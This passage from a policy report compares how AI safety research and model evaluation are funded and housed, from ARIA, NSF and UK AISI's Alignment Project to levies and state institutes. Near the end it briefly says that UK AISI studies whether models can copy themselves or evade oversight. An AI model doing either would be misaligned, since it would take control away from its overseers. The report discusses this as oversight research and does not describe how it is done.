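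Unlike ARIA, a research council that had advertised an £18 million grant would almost certainly have awarded it. If Dalrymple was right about the models, much of the money would then have paid for abilities that companies were about to produce anyway. But some of the burden of ARIA's change of course fell on applicants. ARIA had opened the second phase to everyone, so teams without first-phase money could have spent weeks on bids that nobody would read. ARIA did let existing projects run to their planned end, and it left the contracts for the tools unchanged.

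The programme also shows that a mission agency can fund people whom a council would struggle to reach. The teams that ARIA's *Funded projects* lists for the theoretical work include groups at Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa, as well as non-profits and two independent researchers.

Safeguarded AI was not designed to check what developers say about their models, and it is unlikely to do much of that directly. Dalrymple expects developers to use the free tools to train better models, which would make them more the programme's partners than subjects of its scrutiny. The work could still help an outsider contradict a company in one way. If a developer claims that AI-written software meets a specification, a proof checker can show whether the supplied proof holds, regardless of who paid for the checker. A failed proof would show only that the developer had not established its claim, not that the software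 is unsafe. The method also works only for claims that can be stated mathematically, and few people would know how to state "our model does not deceive users" that way.

### The chair's departure

ARIA's founding chair, Matt Clifford, had also advised the prime minister on AI. In early September 2026, a year after the government reappointed him, he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs and planned to remain ARIA's chair. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, an ARIA spokesperson told the news site Sifted that the department responsible for ARIA had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust mitigations", under which Clifford would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. ARIA buys a licence from Anthropic, and Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the licence discussions and could not see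 them.

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah MP called Matt Clifford's dual role at ARIA and Anthropic "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by recusal (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford announced his resignation three days later. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, and he agreed to stay until 6 November at the business secretary's request (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Business and Trade Committee asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

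Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and nothing suggests that he shaped Safeguarded AI. By Dalrymple's account, the director and the executives decided to change the programme a year before Clifford took the job.

Recusal is a weak answer for the chair of an agency that funds so much AI research, because a decision about an AI safety programme can affect Anthropic without anyone mentioning the company. It would have been a fair answer to a narrower conflict, such as whether to renew the licence. The appearance of a conflict would also have given readers good reason to discount any ARIA finding that cleared an Anthropic model or damaged a competitor.

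ARIA has other links to developers. Its board includes Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, advises ARIA, and DeepMind supplies AI tools to ARIA-funded researchers as an unpaid partner. These links probably help a programme on new materials, but an ARIA programme to test Google's models would need different overseers.

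### Panels and directors compared

Peer review spreads the choice of projects across many people, so a company or minister would have to influence a lot of them to keep a subject from being funded. But panels tend to favour proposals that nobody objects to. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 6, 6 and 2 out of 6, and give another 5 each. The second has the higher average, although two of the three reviewers preferred the first. A plan to test a developer's claim with an unproven method could easily divide reviewers like this.

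Councils, like programme directors, can fund proposals that divide reviewers. They can do this by letting each reviewer save one proposal from rejection regardless of its average score, which keeps the choice spread across several people. Relying on a single director is riskier for researchers, because a whole subject can lose support at once if the director leaves or changes their mind.

University employment also helps council-funded researchers stay independent of AI developers. A professor with a permanent post keeps her salary even if a developer dislikes her paper, and councils generally expect the researchers they fund to publish. But the people who run the experiments, who may be the first to notice a problem, have less protection. Their contracts often end with the grant, and some of them will soon be applying for jobs at the same developers.

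Reviewers may also have company ties, which are hard to avoid in a small field. If a third of the qualified reviewers had such ties, a council that picked three at random would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one of them. Excluding them all would remove many of the people who know the subject best. A more practical rule would require every reviewer to declare company money, and bar those with ties to a developer only from reviewing proposals that test that developer's models or a direct competitor's. Councils could fill the gaps with statisticians or medical researchers, who can judge whether an experiment is sound even if they are less able to tell whether it resembles how people use a model.

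## Funding jointly with foundations and companies

A pooled fund accepts money from developers, although a research council can exclude a reviewer for doing the same. This is usually because a government wants a bigger programme than it would pay for alone. Foundations join because they can get a public body to spend its own money on a neglected subject they care about, and can rely on that body's staff and reviewers.

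### How a pooled fund works

One contributor, normally a public body, runs the fund. It agrees a purpose with the others, writes the call for proposals and organises the review. After the final selection, one or more of the funders sign an agreement with each researcher's university or non-profit.

Contributors can support a joint programme without pooling their cash. A company may give computing power, a foundation may sign its own agreements with a few projects, and a venture investor may buy a stake in a start-up that applied. The government gets more research for each pound of public money, and the investor may make a profit. A developer gets methods it can use and credit for supporting independent research, even if none of that research examines its own models.

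A contributor can influence a fund when it helps set the subject, judges proposals, agrees the contract terms or decides whether to pay again. A contributor that promises not to judge proposals can still influence the fund at the other stages.

### NSF and Open Philanthropy

In February 2023 NSF opened a safety programme with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for about 18 awards of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned budget.

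The call excluded proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. For example, a self-driving car that recognises more pedestrians is safer, but its maker already has good reason to pay for that improvement. Applicants had to define what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. Without such rules, researchers could relabel much ordinary AI research as safety work.

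NSF also excluded research on protecting systems from deliberate attack. A team that wanted to show how easily users could trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions would have needed other funding.

NSF ran the peer review and made the award decisions. The foundations could only observe, with access to the proposals, panel summaries and anonymised reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. The foundations therefore had most of their influence before anyone applied, when they helped bring about a programme on this subject. This shaped the research agenda, but every applicant could see the result in the call.

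Open Philanthropy's access to NSF proposals could hurt applicants who did badly there. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, as the largest philanthropic funder in the field. It was therefore the foundation these applicants were most likely to ask next, and it had already seen their proposals and the criticism of them. Giving a developer the same access would be much worse, because the developer could read a plan to test its model before the test began.

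NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The total is close to the budget for one of the programme's two years, so it probably does not account for all the money. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles and power systems, or methods for training such machines safely. Two deal with AI that generates text or other sequences, including a Harvard project on mathematically grounded checks for systems like ChatGPT.

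The project most likely to produce findings that contradict a company is at the University of Virginia. Researchers there planned to stress-test existing self-driving software with rare but realistic situations. They also planned to improve the software to keep the failures from recurring, which a company might welcome.

The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has archived the call without naming a successor. Its newer AI institutes do not replace an open call on the subject. The programme shows that a foundation can add money without taking part in selection. It also shows that such a partnership does little to make funding for a subject permanent, since NSF only committed to two years.

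### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the extra £12 million, and Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among the other new partners. UK AISI gave no figure for any contributor except OpenAI.

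#### Who set the subject

UK AISI's researchers wrote the agenda. UK AISI said in a post introducing it that some areas were more detailed largely because its teams and collaborators had worked on them. For example, many questions concerned debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge answers they could not check alone. Applicants could propose other subjects, and UK AISI pointed them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas.

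UK AISI also appointed advisers to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. They included Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Both are qualified to advise on alignment, but a fund meant to test developers' claims would need to keep people with such ties out of decisions about which claims to test.

#### Who chose the projects

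The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted a short outline, including a problem statement of up to 500 words. UK AISI research sponsors judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The timetable allowed one week for this stage.

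UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, or about one in eight. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its proposal with help from a sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and 60 won grants. An applicant's chances thus depended mostly on the first stage, which UK AISI's own staff judged.

Companies did have a formal role in the second stage. Under the guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and Anthropic and AWS are among the funders it names. UK AISI's separate *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that a selection board makes the final decision and that conflicts of interest will be considered. Neither document limits the weight of a company's score, requires the company to publish its criteria, or expressly bars a developer from scoring a proposal to test its own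 model.

It is unclear whether Anthropic or AWS used this right. In its account of the awards, UK AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed proposals, but does not mention scores from contributors.

OpenAI was in a different position because it joined after reviewers had scored the applications. It says its money pays for more of the projects that had already passed. This timing is a better safeguard than a promise to behave well, since a donor can hardly influence scores already given. It would not protect a second round, in which OpenAI would contribute from the start and could score proposals under the same rule.

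LawZero, one of the winners, is a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund. UK AISI does not say that advisers choose grants, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in this decision. Even so, a fund in such a small field should publish who withdrew from which decisions.

#### What the contract allowed

The grant agreement was between the host institution and whichever funders paid for the project. Researchers kept ownership of what they produced, while the Alignment Project received a free worldwide licence to use it and to pass that right on to others. Start-ups could receive venture capital in exchange for shares. UK AISI told applicants that limits on publication would depend on the project and the source of its money. That is a poor arrangement for research that might embarrass a contributor, because the team would apply without knowing whether it could publish.

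Grant money could not pay for lobbying, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* defines to include attempts to influence regulation. This restriction is normal for public money, but a team that found a dangerous fault would need other funding to campaign for a new rule about it.

The three projects UK AISI chose to describe are all about building safer systems or understanding them better. LawZero is designing an AI system in which one component checks the hypotheses another proposes. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. None of these projects is meant to check a developer's claims about a particular model, though the research may be excellent. The call asked mainly for ways to reduce risk, so the other 57 projects probably include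 few such checks.

#### How it ended

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK government both said that a second round would open that summer. AISI later posted a notice that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, and the team that ran the project has left AISI.

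Extra money from companies nearly doubled the fund but did not secure a second round. UK AISI had announced a plan for that round without committing to it, so a researcher who turned down another job in the hope of applying that summer had no recourse. The first-round grants were a firmer commitment, but UK AISI recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months, so many of those teams will soon need new money.

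### Designs that separate the payer from the work

A fund can take an industry's money while giving the industry less say than the Alignment Project's rules allow. One example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have traditionally each provided about half of its core funding. One committee chooses and oversees the research, and a separate committee, which had no part in choosing it, reviews the final reports. The institute publishes that review alongside the results, whether or not the results suit the sponsors.

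Its best-known project was a reanalysis of findings that industry disputed. In 1993 Harvard's Six Cities study linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it set limits on such particles in 1997. Opponents demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised participants to keep it confidential. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis, and a team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski received access to the data. In 2000 the team reported that it had reproduced the original results and that they largely held up under other methods. Industrial opponents of the standard could not easily dismiss the reanalysis, because vehicle makers helped fund the institute.

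The design has weaknesses. The institute consults its sponsors about its research plans, so vehicle makers have some say over which questions it studies, though they do not control the answers. A reanalysis can also give regulators a reason to delay. The EPA had already acted, but a regulator that waited for Krewski's team would have lost three years. And an institute that gets half its money from one regulator could lose that money if a new government dislikes research on pollution.

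An AI fund would also lack one of the institute's advantages, because its researchers would often need a developer's permission to examine a model. The institute's researchers can measure air pollution and count deaths without a vehicle maker's permission. Copying the two committees would protect the findings, but it would not get researchers access to the models.

#### A common fund for assessments

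Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the people who assess their models. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each large company at the spending levels they cite.

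Koivula and Tlaie worry mainly about assessors who depend on their clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. A common fund would remove the direct payment from developer to assessor. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors so that none works with the same developer for too long, and giving them a protected way to report interference.

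One weak point in the plan is how the fund would start. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, but the founding companies could still write narrow rules about what it may examine. Contributions would also be voluntary, at least at first.

#### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

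The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a larger role for government. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards and oversee them. The clearinghouse would use fees from developers that opted in to support auditors, and it would assign an auditor to each audit.

How auditors are assigned matters as much as how they are funded. Suppose only three of ten accredited auditors are thorough enough to find a certain fault. A developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid all three. If the clearinghouse instead picks an auditor at random for each audit, the developer has a 30% chance of getting one of the three in a single audit and about a 66% chance of getting at least one over three audits. Random assignment thus weakens the selection effect in Holman and Bruner's model.

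According to the proposal, AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the developers or by firms they choose. This overlooks the state institutes, although developers can usually decide whether to give those institutes access. A more serious problem is that the scheme is optional, so a developer that expected an embarrassing audit could stay out, and the public would learn mostly about companies that expected to do well. Governments could discourage this by refusing to buy unaudited models.

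The federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. Its clearinghouse would face the same pressure, since a president who could replace its leaders might also influence which firms it accredits. Having one body accredit firms and another assign them to audits would help, because a politician would then have to control both to get an audit assigned to a friendly firm.

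An auditor checks a given model against agreed standards, usually within weeks, while a research grant can pay someone to discover that the standards miss something important. A clearinghouse could produce credible contradictory findings more regularly than a research fund, but it would still need researchers elsewhere to invent better tests.

### Who can withdraw, and when

The source of the money determines who can end a programme after an unwelcome result.

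| Arrangement | Who can withdraw | When |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gift | The donor | At renewal, or before a later instalment if the agreement allows it |
| Matched funding | Either side | At the same points, and one side's exit may release the other |
| Opt-in fee | The developer | Before joining, or at the exit date in the rules |
| Compulsory levy | The government or legislature | When it changes the law or redirects the proceeds |

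A gift is safest once the money is in the fund's account. This matters more when the fund pays researchers monthly in arrears, as the Alignment Project does. If a donor also paid in instalments, it could still hold much of the gift when the first results appeared. A fund can avoid this problem by awarding grants only once it has enough cash to pay them in full.

Matching can give a company more power over a fund than its own contribution would. Suppose a government adds £1 for every £1 that companies give, and five developers give £2 million each, for a total of £20 million. If one developer leaves, the fund loses £4 million: the developer's £2 million and the £2 million that matched it. The government could avoid this risk and still give companies an incentive to contribute by fixing its own contribution for the whole programme once the companies have first paid in.

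Gifts in kind make independence even harder to protect. In October 2026 the British government announced a new body to develop defences against disease outbreaks and other biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is computing and model credits, access to models, and technical support. The lab is meant to be an independent non-profit, and most of its initial work does not require it to criticise either company. But it will also study biological risks that AI makes worse. If it found that an Anthropic model increased those risks, it would be reporting on a company that supplied up to a third of its announced resources and some of its tools.

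A compulsory levy prevents companies from cutting their contributions when they dislike a study. In Britain, gambling operators used to fund research on gambling harm through donations, but since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy of up to 1.1% of their takings after paying out winnings. The government allots a fifth of the proceeds to research, which UKRI manages.

An AI levy could use the rate that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, but a country without large developers could not easily tax data centres built elsewhere. It could instead tax AI services sold within its borders. A 0.5% levy on annual sales of £2 billion would raise £10 million a year. Companies would probably pass some of this on to customers, and would dispute which products counted as AI.

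A levy also gives the government more power over the fund. Ministers could lower the rate, spend the money on something else, or give the companies that pay it seats on the board in return. The law should therefore name the research body that receives the money and keep those companies off its selection panels. However, a fund can start receiving voluntary gifts within months, while a levy may take years to legislate.

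### Does company money compromise a fund?

Company money can influence what a fund supports even if nobody rigs a decision. People who run a fund want it to continue, and they know which grants would annoy a contributor. They can avoid trouble by writing a call for proposals about theory or by advising an applicant to study an older model. Nobody outside would notice, and the staff might sincerely believe they were improving the research.

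UK AISI has another reason to be cautious about taking company money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In the same month, an official there could need OpenAI to provide a model for testing, help fund a grant round and tolerate a critical paper. Refusing the money would remove the easiest of these pressures to remove, though the other two would remain.

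Defenders of pooled funds reply that no recipient answers to the donor. This is mostly true of the Alignment Project's first round, because OpenAI's money arrived after the review and professors with grants from the fund have the same job protection as those with council grants. Refusing OpenAI's contribution would also have meant giving up enough money for roughly 12 of the 60 projects, at the average grant size of about £450,000.

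The reply does not cover applicants who hope for money in a later round, or the people who choose the recipients. It is also weaker for Anthropic and AWS, which had the right to score proposals. These risks seem acceptable for a fund that supports mathematics and economics, because a company has little reason to suppress results in those fields. But they are serious enough for a fund meant to test developers' claims that the public body should refuse company money unless the developer accepts strict terms.

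Such terms are not hard to write. The developer would pay its full contribution before the call opened and could not reclaim it. It would not read or score proposals, which goes further than NSF's rule for its partner foundations. The call would state that researchers may study contributors' models, and every grant agreement would let them publish without a contributor's consent. The fund would also limit each developer's share to what the fund could afford to lose. A limit of 10% would have cut OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project by about half.

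Outsiders would still need a way to check that the terms worked. The fund could publish how many proposals to test a contributor's model it received and accepted, and why it rejected the rest. Learning how contributors respond to criticism would take longer. If a developer gave money again after the fund had paid for a paper refuting one of the developer's claims, that would be better evidence of its response to criticism than any promise.

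## Building a research institute inside government

Because a state institute employs its own staff, it can offer them security clearances and regular meetings with the prime minister's advisers, which a grant that pays for a researcher's time can't. It can also move staff onto a new question at once and test models that developers have not yet released.

### What an institute can do that a grant cannot

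An institute's director can move staff onto a new model the day it arrives, whereas UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which is quick for a grant scheme, takes about ten weeks to choose a project. Staff can also keep improving the same tools from one project to the next. UK AISI built Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. The drawback is that a director or minister can just as easily move people off a question, which is much harder to do to a professor with a five-year grant.

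Some tests also require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, someone must know the right answer and be authorised to know it. UK AISI handles such questions with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. In *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN investigation from August 2026, Gold quotes the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler as saying that it is difficult for anyone outside government to measure whether a model has classified information and might leak it.

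Secrecy makes the results harder for everyone else to check. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards block all help with chemical weapons, and the institute gets useful answers to 30 of its 100 classified questions. The institute can publish the number but not the questions, so readers have to decide whether to trust the developer or the institute. A second team with clearance, perhaps from an allied government, could repeat the test and publish whether it got a similar number, which would add a lot of credibility at modest expense.

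Testing before release has a similar limitation. A fault found at that stage can be fixed before it hurts anyone, which is the best outcome for safety, but the public may never learn that the developer's first claims were wrong. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in August 2026 that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

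The institute's most unusual advantage is its access to ministers. On 29 November 2026 UK AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. His office and the institute both published the letter the next day; the institute's version is de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, a summary of a BBC report, the letter said AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. Burnham told MPs the same day that he wanted world leaders to agree global rules at the G20 summit in Manchester. By Tuesday the letter was news in Denmark, where Fischer-Nielsen (2026) wrote in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that it had raised eyebrows around the world.

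UK AISI also has a more permanent route to Downing Street. In September the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She can take findings to Downing Street without going through several layers of officials. The arrangement could become awkward if the institute's research undercut a policy she had helped write.

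### Britain and the United States compared

The best-known comparison of the two largest English-speaking institutes is Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026. It put the year's funding for CAISSI, then still called CAISI, at about $15 million, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much, with more than three times the staff. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), might be expected to favour bigger institutes. The figures match government documents reasonably well, but they need some explanation.

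The American $15 million combines $10 million from Congress with $5 million that is half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The $10 million is a ceiling, so the center's parent agency could spend less. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the spending law, which allows "up to $10,000,000" for the center out of at least $55 million for the agency's AI work. Gold's figure of "less than $15 million" is compatible with this.

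DSIT (2025), the spending plan of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, allots UK AISI £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. After the plan appeared, UK AISI's website still advertised £66 million a year. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million equals $161 million, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times the American figure. This is almost certainly where "almost six times" came from. The £60 million planned for the current year is about $80 million, or 5.4 times the American figure. Leaving out the American loan would give eight times, which may explain why press comparisons vary so much.

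DSIT described the £60 million as enough to maintain current operations, though a flat sum buys less each year as salaries rise. HM Treasury has since promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spread that evenly over the three years from April 2027, UK AISI would have £100 million a year, about nine times what CAISSI had in 2026.

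| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £60 million planned for 2026-27 (about $80 million), before the extra £120 million | About $15 million for the year to September 2026 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Roughly 30 |
| Legal basis | No founding statute and no power to compel developers | No founding statute and no power to compel developers |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce |
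| Output | More than 30 models tested by March 2026, a report on trends in frontier AI, and free testing software | Evaluations and technical guidance, with fewer public results since June 2026 |

The staff and budget figures both understate the gap between Britain and the United States. Britain's "over 100" counts only technical staff, while the American figure appears to cover all staff. The AI Security Institute also lists its priority use of public supercomputers separately from its £66 million budget.

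#### What they publish

A recent UK AISI study compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on hacking tasks. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Another UK AISI study, published in *Science*, examined how chatbots persuade people. These studies help outsiders understand AI in general, but they don't dispute any particular developer's claims about its own product.

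Transformer found a more direct measure in the documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from CAISSI. This is good evidence that UK AISI finds vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that CAISSI doesn't, because developers choose what to include, and in June the Trump administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments. CAISSI had earlier published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, so it clearly could do the work.

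#### Neither has a law behind it

Ministers set up UK AISI without an act of Parliament and could close it the same way. In October 2025, a peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, restated the institute's research role and left most regulation to existing regulators. Narayan has since sounded more willing to legislate. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison is less favourable to UK AISI than he probably intended, because the inspectors, though far too few, had a legal right to enter mills, and the institute has no equivalent power.

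An institute without a statute also has loose obligations to the legislature. The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet UK AISI in July 2026, but the institute did not confirm the request until September, when it offered a date on which MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told the director that this was no way for a public institution to treat Parliament. One slow reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that an institute inside a ministry answers the ministry's requests before Parliament's. This may matter to critics of a developer, because a parliamentary committee is one of the few places where the institute's staff could be questioned in public about their findings.

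The same letter lists Narayan as a minister in the Cabinet Office and in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A body that exists only as part of a ministry must move whenever a reorganisation requires it.

In the United States, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed the bill to offer. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the smaller bill would let CAISSI do what it does now, only "a little bit better".

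A statute would make CAISSI harder to abolish, but it would not ensure that the government uses its findings. An institute can have good researchers and early access to models and still have no effect on what its government does. CAISSI seems to have tested the model only days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, and Transformer reports that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the decision. A group of officials and business leaders close to the president had more influence. Gold adds that the White House kept CAISSI out of meetings between agencies.

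### Where to put the institute

Governments find it easier to set up an institute than to equip it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying what companies do. Where an institute sits in government affects how well equipped it is, because its location determines whom it can hire, what confidential information it can hold and who can overrule it.

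#### Inside a ministry

An institute inside a ministry can get funding quickly and work closely with other parts of government. The British Treasury could add £120 million to UK AISI in one announcement, and the institute's staff already work with the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. In October 2026 the staff were helping to plan the country's response to serious incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

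An institute inside a ministry is less neutral, because the ministry usually has to promote the industry as well. DSIT (2026), the department's annual report, lists growth and prosperity first among the department's four priorities and mentions UK AISI under the third, "technology you can trust". When the government announced UK AISI's extra money, it also welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the AI Biosecurity Lab. An official could easily find it inconvenient to publish a damaging finding about either company in the same week. DSIT also reserves the right to move research money away from programmes that do not deliver what it expects, and nothing in its spending plan counts criticising anyone as success for UK AISI.

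Australia has followed the British model on a smaller scale, placing its institute in the industry and science department with a commitment of A$29.9 million. Canada's institute is also attached to a ministry responsible for industry, but CIFAR runs its researcher-led projects and the National Research Council runs the government-directed ones. Its C$50 million over five years comes to about US$7 million a year, roughly half of CAISSI's annual funding. That is too little to employ a large staff of testers, so it makes sense to spread the money among existing researchers. Doing so also means that someone other than the ministry chooses at least some of the research questions.

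#### Inside a standards or technical agency

NIST writes measurement methods and technical standards for industries from construction to computing but does not regulate them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, uses this record to argue for more money. ARI (2026) and 25 other signatories, including the software company Workday, told Congress that NIST had been "trusted and impartial" for over a century. Companies may well be more open with such an agency than with one that can fine them.

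But a reputation for impartiality did not protect CAISSI from the White House. Standards work is also slow, since it depends on agreement among many companies, and presidents have no particular reason to pay attention to NIST. Some members of Congress have therefore considered moving CAISSI to the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Some in the administration would rather give the testing to the National Security Agency, whose secrecy rules would make it even harder to publish anything. A move probably wouldn't solve the main problem. CAISSI lost influence because the White House preferred to make decisions itself, and it could still do so whichever department CAISSI was in.

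Japan, like the United States, placed its institute inside an existing agency. The Information-technology Promotion Agency is a public body that works on software, cybersecurity and technical qualifications. Several ministries help oversee the institute, which makes it harder for any one of them to control its work but means it must consult more people before acting.

#### Inside a university or laboratory

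Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, so it did not have to build an organisation from nothing. University staff can publish as academics normally do, and a minister who wants to suppress a paper has to pressure the university first. But a university has no natural way to handle classified information or warn a minister overnight, and its researchers may depend on the same companies as other academics for access and grants.

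South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory that can supply engineers, equipment and a payroll from the first day. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, which is more legal protection than the British or American body has. But the laboratory also develops AI and helps Korean companies use it, so a safety team there might have to criticise a product that its colleagues had helped to build.

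In January 2025, India announced a network in which a government programme coordinates projects at universities and research institutes. Pressuring one university into silence would not silence the others, and India has so many languages that it needs testers in many places. But the network is badly suited to examining an unreleased model, because the developer would have to agree terms with every university involved. Funding is also limited. When the government approved its national AI programme in 2024, it allotted about 0.2% of the budget, under $2.5 million over five years, to the part that now includes the institute.

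#### Inside a regulator

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make its researchers less dependent on a developer's goodwill than researchers at any other institution on this list.

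However, the legal powers change the research. A finding may become evidence in a case, so lawyers have to check it and the company has a right to respond, which can take months. Developers will also be more careful about what they volunteer to people who can fine them. The Office also has to promote European AI, so it faces the same conflict as a ministry.

A country without frontier developers would probably be unwise to build a small copy of UK AISI. If Narayan is right that only two governments see frontier models before release, a third is unlikely to join them, and without early access it would have much less need for a ministry's speed and secrecy. Such a country would do better to fund a university or public laboratory with a written right to publish, and to have two or three security-cleared officials in a ministry to receive warnings from allies.

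### How the mandate limits the research

The risks an institute studies can change quickly, wherever it sits in government. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the decision to the chair of the Commons science committee.

Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, he wrote, because his department was dealing with those through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He had also created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and had told the institute to test models "wherever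 they come from, open or closed".

Kyle kept risks from the models themselves within the institute's work, though a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded them. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from models as well as from people who misuse them. UK AISI still studies alignment, the control of AI systems that may not do what people want, and whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. The persuasion study in *Science* would have fitted the old name at least as well as the new one, and the institute's list of research areas includes AI's influence on people's opinions, along with the resilience of society as AI spreads.

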